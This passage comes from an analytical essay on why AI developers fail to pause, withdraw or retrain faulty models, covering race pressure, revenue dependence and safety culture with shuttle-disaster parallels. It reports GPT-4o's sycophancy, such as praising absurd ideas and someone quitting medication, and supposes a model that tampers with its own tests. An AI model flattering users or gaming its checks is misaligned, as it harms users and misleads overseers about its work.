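None of these commits Anthropic to delaying in a close race with even one careless rival, where race pressure is strongest. The first follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

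The policy also covers cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a "marginal risk" argument, that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Its Risk Report must then discuss the benefits of keeping its existing models as well as of building stronger ones, so the same comparison with rivals can support both a decision not to withdraw and a decision not to pause. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report.

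Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, stronger models were already available by the time a long laboratory study of biological risk was finished. The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

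Another reason for the change, which Williams and Freund mention, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In the decision rule, this incentive could have lowered p, the perceived probability of harm. Weak tests and the incentive would have been problems even without rivals, so race pressure explains only part of the change.

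According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company decided on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing looks suspicious, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff had seen discussion of a similar approach as early as January 2025. That suggests the company did not rewrite the policy just to clear one model.

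Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the collective-action argument and the admission that the feared situation, one developer pausing while careless rivals advance, "has not yet arisen".

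Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable. Habryka recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described the policy as binding. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit safety-minded staff. Thomas admitted to being one of many employees who had presented the early policy as firmer than it was, but considered version 3.0 an improvement.

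Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. Williams and Freund became less critical as they studied the policy. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it to justify weakening their own policies.

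### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had added a comparable clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

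Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser in one respect, because a rival about to cross a threshold could trigger it, while OpenAI's requires an actual release. OpenAI's last condition sets a minimum that depends on how careless the rival is. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because several companies could each correctly judge that their own adjustment added little to the danger, even if the adjustments together added a lot.

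### The case against pausing alone

The argument behind these clauses has three premises:

1. If one developer pauses, its rivals will continue.
2. The developer that pauses will lose ground.
3. Less careful developers will then be in front.

A pause by one developer alone would therefore make the world less safe. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators.

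The first premise is partly right. In one of Gan's simulations, one lab cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 percent to almost nothing, while its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three slowed as much as the first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when a firm convincingly commits to being more careful.

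Whether a developer races can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can hold each other to a safer pace, and a leader that has gone too far stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds. A developer could reply that companies do hide their progress, and that it cannot let its future depend on a rival's restraint.

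How much ground a lab loses by pausing depends on the length of the pause. Under the formula Gan uses for the contest, a lab has a 33 percent chance of winning commercial leadership if it finishes at the same time as two rivals, 32 percent if it finishes a month after them, and 17 percent if it finishes a year after them. Computing capacity also keeps growing during a slowdown, so halving a lab's research delays it by only about four months over an 18-month race. Customers and investors might react to a pause more severely than the formula implies, and a developer cannot always know in advance how long its pause will last. Even so, the second premise is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks than for one with no end date.

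The third premise is the hardest to check, because any developer can believe that it is the careful one. In all three cases that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses, the actor justified going faster by its belief that it was better at safety than others, but at most one developer can be the most careful. If the company that gains from a pause is about as careful as the one that paused, the argument fails.

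Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the pause also removes one source of danger. Gan's simulation assumes equally careful labs, but its figures give a rough break-even point. The lone pause would make things worse overall only if the two remaining labs' monthly risk, summed over the race, rose by more than about two-thirds.

The developers' strongest reply is that a leading company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards work and influence governments. Gan's simulation includes none of these. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. A company that fell far behind might lose that influence, so its rivals might take fewer precautions. But pausing can also influence others. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the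 danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

The argument is therefore a plausible reason for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals to refuse a long, open-ended pause. It gives little reason to refuse a short pause to repair a known fault, to leave a dangerous model on sale, or to patch a model that needs retraining. A company that pauses briefly, withdraws a model or retrains it loses customers or weeks of work, but it rarely loses its place among the leading developers.

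### Same race, different decisions

The race itself lies outside any one company, so only a company's response to it can be an organizational common cause. Companies in the same race have responded differently. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for more than two years, and the commitment's original exception was narrower than the one OpenAI later adopted. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, on its own and at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI, which had reserved the right to adjust its requirements, paused some of its training in August and September 2026.

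Companies may make different decisions because they hold different positions in the race, so different decisions do not prove that the cause is internal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms with the same aims can behave differently just because one is ahead. Written policies are better evidence of an internal cause because different versions can be applied to the same event, leaving the company's rules as the only difference. Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, but no catastrophe is imminent. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would still have been committed to its own safeguards. Under its 2024 policy, it could have considered lowering them. Under its 2026 policy, it would have no commitment to pause.

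Those rules are within the developer's control and can affect several corrections, so they pass the first two tests for an organizational common cause. The third test is whether removing the condition would improve the decisions. For a long pause, that depends on whether the argument against pausing unilaterally is right. If it is, a developer that doesn't pause has not necessarily failed. That argument is much weaker for short pauses, withdrawals and retraining, and a company that made all of these decisions out of fear of its rivals would probably make better ones without that fear.

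## Dependence on revenue from deployed models

Revenue dependence is a developer's need for income from deployed models to meet its costs, its commitments and its investors' expectations. This need could make it hard for a developer to correct a model even if it had no rivals. Revenue dependence overlaps with race pressure, because customers who leave often go to a competitor. But a truce among developers would relieve race pressure without reducing their need for revenue.

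A company's revenue is a poor guide to how much it depends on that revenue. A firm that earns $50 billion a year can switch off a product for a month if it owes little and has large reserves, but will find this far harder if it has already promised all its income to suppliers.

### How revenue affects each decision

Withdrawing a model most directly costs a developer the income it earned. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Withdrawing one model would cost less than that if customers accepted an older one in its place. A pause has no immediate cost, but it delays income from the next model, which matters when sales depend on a steady supply of better models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the company's slower growth that quarter to a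 period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Retraining can also reduce income, because some customers may like a model less if it refuses more requests or flatters them less.

A correction can also lose a developer revenue by disrupting customers who have built their work around a model. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought more than $10 million. Retraining can break such customers' software, just as withdrawing the model does, because instructions that worked with the old version may fail with the new one. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow patch to a thorough repair. A pause hardly affects these customers, because the model they use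 stays on sale.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move these customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Under such contracts, a short service interruption would cost Anthropic less if customers still had to pay, but more if it let them cancel or sue.

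Anthropic has far less freedom with its own suppliers. By November 2026 it had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, in agreements that run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value and must pay for that share whether or not it uses the computers.

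These commitments affect the three corrections differently. Withdrawing a model reduces income while the payments continue. Retraining becomes cheaper in one sense, because it can use computers that the company has to pay for anyway. The effect on a pause depends on its length and on how scarce computing power is. Anthropic was so short of it in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, which cost much more than long-term contracts. In the first half of the year, it spent about four times as much on computing for research and development as on computing to serve customers. A developer in that position could pause a training run, use the computers to serve customers and rent less at short notice, so a brief pause might save money. That saving will shrink as the long-term capacity arrives, and a long pause could then leave the company paying for idle machines with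 no new model to sell.

Investors' expectations can matter more than the revenue itself. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth. A 1 percent fall in the share price would reduce the value of their shares by $15 billion, more than two and a half months of the company's revenue. The company would lose no cash, but raising new funds would become more expensive.

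Of the possible corrections, a pause probably worries investors most, because the share price depends so heavily on future models. Retraining may worry them least, since a company can do it without an announcement. Investors' expectations therefore favor the least visible correction, which may not be the one the fault requires. However, shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to grow. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal form requires it to balance their financial interests against the public benefit, and outside shareholders hold a minority of the votes.

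Employees are also investors, so a correction that lowers the share price reduces their own wealth. For example, an engineer with $4 million in company shares who reports a fault serious enough to justify a pause would lose $400,000 if news of the pause lowered the share price by 10 percent. The manager who passes the warning on and the executive who acts on it face the same kind of loss, whichever correction the fault calls for. In the decision rule, staff wealth can therefore lower p, the perceived probability of harm, as well as raise the cost of correcting.

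Owning shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster would destroy their value. The effect probably depends on when staff can sell. Someone who must hold shares for ten years has a reason to fix a slow-growing fault, while someone who can sell in three months has a reason to postpone bad news. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This weakens the motive of personal enrichment, but the founders still have more to give if the share price is high.

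### How much room the companies have

Anthropic could afford to withdraw a model for a short time. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. In November, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which raised another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A month with no revenue would have cost it about 2.5 percent of this combined total. The risk of bankruptcy therefore doesn't explain a refusal to withdraw a dangerous model for a few weeks.

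The pressure comes from commitments due between late 2027 and the end of 2030. They average about $117 billion a year, nearly three-quarters more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that failing to meet some obligations might put the company in default on others, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computers. The financial cost of a correction could therefore rise slowly as revenue falls, then jump if the company misses an obligation.

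OpenAI has less room to forgo revenue. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It needed investors to cover the loss, and investors look for growth. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Dependence on revenue and investors may make a pause harder, but OpenAI still paused some of its training in August and September, during the loss-making quarter.

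Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers fill a prospectus with every conceivable risk, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. The sentence about growth is better evidence because it describes a financial need that follows from the contracts.

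Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the same document. In this reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will adopt most of its own proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry joins. The business plan relies on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If that is right, pausing the most dangerous kind of research would also mean suspending its plan for covering its expenses. But a company may be more cautious than it admits to people about to buy its shares.

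### The flattering model

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, included a launch, a rollback, a removal, a return and a retirement within ten months. It is the best-documented case of users' preferences conflicting with a developer's corrections.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun to reward the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

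Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could confirm their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, add that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

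Users quickly posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas or applauded someone for giving up medication. On April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, although software developers could still buy access to it. The company did this to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system, not for safety, but the change did have a safety benefit. OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 gave flattering replies less than 6 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. Many users were furious, and some said they had lost a friend. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for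 paying subscribers, and they had it within a week.

GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. In September, OpenAI began to withdraw it partially by sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to newer models. At the end of January 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o for the suicides of relatives.

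Revenue probably influenced the launch, because approval and daily return visits closely track what eventually brings in subscriptions. But a charity that wanted to please its users might have trusted the same results, and the missing test was a technical gap. The evidence against the update was also vague at the time, so the failure to retrain before release was mild.

Revenue had little to do with the speed of the rollback. OpenAI had the earlier version ready, subscribers kept paying, and the fault was making the product look ridiculous. Commercial interest and safety both favored the correction. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no earlier version to restore.

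The return of GPT-4o in August fits a revenue explanation best. OpenAI restored the model to paying users, some of whom had threatened to cancel. It also had its own measurements showing that GPT-4o flattered users more than its replacement did. Still, a company could reasonably think that removing a model people relied on, without notice, was itself harmful. The first of the lawsuits came about two weeks after the return. On the evidence available the week of the return, the decision was questionable but not clearly a failed correction. Keeping the model through the autumn, as reports of harm accumulated, is harder to defend.

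By the time the company retired the model, withdrawing it cost less because hardly anyone still used it, and the lawsuits had raised the expected loss from keeping it. Under the decision rule, either change would lead to withdrawal, so the retirement is not evidence of which mattered more.

Users' approval affected the model's training and the decisions to launch it and bring it back, so the case is modest evidence for a common cause that spans retraining and withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a further sign that users' approval affected retraining. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. The case did not involve pausing the training of more capable models.

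### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied whether financial pressure makes companies less safe, but not at AI developers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the financial results and safety records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Accidents are rare, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate precisely, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

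To deal with that problem, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from individual American workplaces and looked for changes in companies' cash that were unrelated to how well they managed safety. Injury rates rose with a company's debts and after sudden losses of cash, and they fell after windfalls. The study also found that higher injury rates substantially reduced a company's value. Companies short of cash therefore seem to cut back on safety even when doing so hurts their shareholders.

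Executives of listed companies are under pressure to meet the earnings forecasts that financial analysts make each quarter. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at the first group, compared with one in 27 at the others, which makes the first group's rate about an eighth higher. The companies that just reached their targets also had heavier workloads and had cut discretionary spending, which often includes safety training and maintenance. The difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more.

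The studies fit some AI developers better than others. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so the findings on low profits and tight financing apply better to OpenAI. The findings on earnings targets have applied more directly to Anthropic since its shares began trading. Workplace injuries result from thousands of small choices about staffing and maintenance, which are more like the small steps of retraining than like a chief executive's decision to pause. Airlines and factories also have established safety regulators, and the effects might have been larger without them.

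A difference of an eighth is also far smaller than the effect in the invented two-state company, where pressure raised the failure rate of each decision from 3.3 to 70 percent. The industry studies report averages over many firms, which could hide a few companies where pressure did overwhelming damage, but they give no reason to assume that such damage is routine. None of the studies tested whether different safety decisions at one company failed together. They support the claim that financial pressure weakens safety, but the claim that it weakens several AI corrections at once still depends on the channels described above.

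Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that safety might suffer at a developer that simply earned less, because it would have less cash. To become less dependent on revenue, a developer would need larger reserves, contracts it can cancel, or investors who have agreed in advance to tolerate interruptions. These changes would make all three corrections easier to afford. Revenue dependence therefore passes the third test for an organizational common cause, but only if it means a lack of financial slack rather than earning money at all.

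### Safety as a selling point

Revenue can also push a developer toward correction. A bank that uses AI to handle its accounts will pay more for a model that does not invent figures or leak data, and will leave a supplier that hides faults. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued in a December 2025 WIRED interview that the market would reward safe AI, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker releasing its crash tests. If she is right, the need for revenue gives a developer a reason to withdraw and retrain bad models promptly.

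The argument is strong for harms that customers notice. In an invented example, a coding model has two faults, each of which does $500 million of damage and would cost $100 million to correct. One sometimes deletes customers' files, and the other helps criminals break into hospitals that are not customers. The company gains by fixing the first fault if angry customers would otherwise take away $200 million of business, but it loses money by fixing the second if lawsuits and bad publicity would cost it only $40 million.

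Customers sometimes represent other people's interests. A hospital that buys an AI system has to answer to its patients and regulators, so it will ask questions on their behalf, but these will be about its own use of the model. It has little reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen, and it gains almost nothing if the developer pauses a training run whose dangers would fall on the whole world.

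Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the related criticism that Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophes, job losses and rogue AI agents only as possible costs to the company. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so leaving out the harm to others is not evidence of indifference. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Anthropic's own loss could then be far smaller than the harm, as Union Carbide's was after Bhopal.

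Customers notice flattery and enjoy it, even though it is harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In such cases, customer satisfaction is a bad sign, and a developer that relies on it will correct too little.

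Anthropic has turned down business on principle at least once. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost government customers and says the dispute may drive away others. The decision was about how customers could use a model, not about correcting a faulty one, and it may also have attracted customers who approved of it. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to give in.

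## Safety culture and the path of warnings

Safety culture consists of the shared habits that determine whether people voice warnings, pass them on and act on them. It mostly affects whether a company's leaders find out that they need to make a correction, whereas race pressure and revenue dependence mostly increase what the company would lose by making one.

An advisory group to the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, but left its meaning open. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It depends both on managers' policies, staffing and rewards and on how staff respond to them. For example, the group advised plants not to base bonuses on output alone and not to punish mistakes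 in ways that encourage people to hide them.

Attitudes are hard to see, so the group proposed looking for visible signs of them. For example, it asked whether managers who delay restarting a reactor for safety reasons use the delay to show staff that safety comes first, and whether junior staff can take a concern directly to the plant manager. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did this.

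### Five steps from a fault to a correction

A warning leads to a correction only if it gets through five steps:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. That person reports it.
3. The people who receive the report believe it.
4. The report reaches someone with the authority to order a correction.
5. That person acts.

At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, a warning failed at the third step. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how the bank's risk department tested its finances and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, it had to sell bonds at a loss, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

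The first four steps determine what leaders believe about a danger, which is p in the decision rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning gets through each of these steps 90 percent of the time. Leaders then hear about 66 percent of faults (0.9⁴). If the rate at one step falls to 30 percent, perhaps because middle managers dismiss any concern that comes without data, leaders hear about 22 percent (0.9³ × 0.3). Making the other three steps perfect would raise that figure only to 30 percent.

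Now suppose the company has three faults, one for each type of correction, and its leaders act on a fault only if they hear of it. The chance that they hear of none of the three is 4 percent if all four steps are sound and 48 percent if one is weak. The calculation treats the three warnings as independent, so the whole increase comes from the weak step they share.

A weak step in the path of warnings is a common cause only if different kinds of warning pass through it. A company might send complaints about its products to one committee and alarms about training runs to another, and lose the complaints while still acting on the alarms. But a habit such as demanding proof or avoiding bad news can spread to every committee.

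At the fifth step, a leader can believe a warning and still decide not to act. This does not lower p directly, but staff who see several warnings lead to no action have less reason to report the next one. Repeated inaction at the fifth step can therefore gradually weaken the second step.

### Normalization of deviance

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA had known for years about a fault in the joints of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own rules as normal.

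Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and the design did not allow for hot gas eroding them. When erosion first occurred, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, describes how this decision became a precedent. Engineers treated later erosion as expected, and each safe flight seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse erosion appeared, they widened the range that they considered normal. NASA had placed the joint in its most critical category, but later reclassified it as having a backup, and in the month before the launch it closed the problem in its reporting system.

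A similar sequence occurred with foam insulation that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. The shuttle's designers had not expected this problem, but foam damaged the heat-resistant tiles so often that NASA came to see it as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece struck one of the boosters, and managers gave the event a lower classification than similar earlier events. Three months later, foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

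The board did not think NASA's staff believed they were gambling. Staff examined incidents one at a time, several normal flights usually followed a bad one, and the agency had no systematic way to track trends. Safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, close to the actual rate up to 2003, 24 safe flights in a row would still occur 62 percent of the time.

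NASA did halt launches, sometimes for months, over faults it recognized as serious, such as wiring malfunctions and cracked parts in a fuel line support. Normalization therefore lowers p most for faults that are familiar and ambiguous. An AI developer might similarly withdraw a model that leaks passwords but keep selling one that sometimes tampers with its own tests, because the last four versions did the same without serious consequences.

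### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was unusually cold and they feared that the O-rings would not seal. They argued their case in a two-and-a-half-hour teleconference with 34 participants. A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and a senior vice president told one of them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers voted without the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection. A NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

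The engineers had noticed and reported the danger but could not convince the managers. NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They had no test data on cold O-rings because the agency had never treated the problem as urgent enough to collect any. Expert testers at OpenAI were in a similar position in 2025, when they felt that GPT-4o's behavior was slightly off but had no test to confirm it. A company that treats missing data as a sign of safety will judge the faults it has studied least to be the safest.

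Columbia's engineers had days instead of hours to act. They saw the foam strike on film the day after launch, formed working groups without waiting for orders, and asked the Department of Defense for images of the wing. Program managers canceled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They asked the team assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images without explaining how, but the team could not determine whether that need existed without the images.

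The warning then weakened as it moved upward. The team estimated the damage with a computer model, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated range. The team reported that its analysis was incomplete, but left out a slide about the need for better images. A manager then gave the mission's leaders a short spoken summary that omitted the uncertainties. The chair of the leaders' meetings was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission, which a long investigation might have delayed.

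Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, people with relevant information stayed silent because they felt too junior or lacked numbers to support their concerns. This happened even though Challenger's engineers faced a small, rigid meeting and Columbia's worked in loose groups spread over several centers. Safety staff made no difference in either case. Nobody had thought to invite them to the Challenger conference, and those at the Columbia meetings listened and agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this weakness to repeated budget cuts and to the safety engineers' dependence on the program they were supposed to check. It found one person holding three safety posts at once.

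After Challenger, NASA redesigned the O-ring joint and changed its organization. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later management decisions had undone many of the organizational changes, and that the causes of the 1986 institutional failure were still present in 2003. The O-ring and foam faults were technically unrelated, so repairing the joint could not protect the shuttle from foam, but NASA classified both known problems and handled objections to them in the same way. The shuttle program is therefore a good example of an organizational common cause, although its two decisions were 17 years apart and neither closely resembles withdrawing or retraining an AI model.

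The board did not discover the resemblance entirely independently. One member, the astronaut Sally Ride, had also served on the Challenger commission, and the chapter comparing the accidents relies heavily on Vaughan's book. Investigators who expect parallels will probably find some. However, the decisions themselves are well documented, and the board also reported differences between the two accidents. For example, engineers left a written record of growing alarm about the O-rings before Challenger, but the board found no such record about foam.

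### Evidence from inside AI developers

Nobody has investigated an AI developer as thoroughly as the board investigated NASA. What exists is testimony from employees, companies' replies and published policies.

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the team working on controlling future superhuman AI. He wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was senior enough to know how the company divided its resources. But his statement describes one person's experience more than two years ago, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's past culture than of its present one.

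In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

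If these accounts are accurate, staff at both companies notice and discuss dangers, but some doubt that their leaders will believe the warnings or act on them. The article can't show how common that doubt is, because employees who trust their executives have less reason to talk to a reporter. Both companies' leaders have also spoken publicly about the same dangers, which makes it more likely that at least some warnings reach them. Anthropic's delay suggests that the fifth step worked at least once, although only the company has described the delay.

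A dispute at OpenAI concerns the second step, reporting. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was the job.

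Outsiders can't settle who is right from these statements. A company has good reasons to protect some information, and the IAEA guidance accepts that managers must sometimes discipline people. But even a justified dismissal can discourage reporting if colleagues believe the person was really fired for raising a concern. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly. Comparing how many safety concerns staff raised before and after October would provide better evidence than either side's account.

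*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) covers more of the industry, assessing the safety policies of twelve companies. On risk culture, which includes training and safety drills, eight companies scored 10 percent or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 percent, followed by Anthropic and xAI at 50 percent. On protecting people who speak up, Anthropic and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75 percent, and OpenAI 25 percent. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less.

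Anthropic received its score for specific promises. Staff could anonymously report violations of its policy to the executive responsible for it, and reports about that executive could go to the board of directors. The company also promised not to use contracts that would stop current or former employees from criticizing it over safety. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework contained no promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

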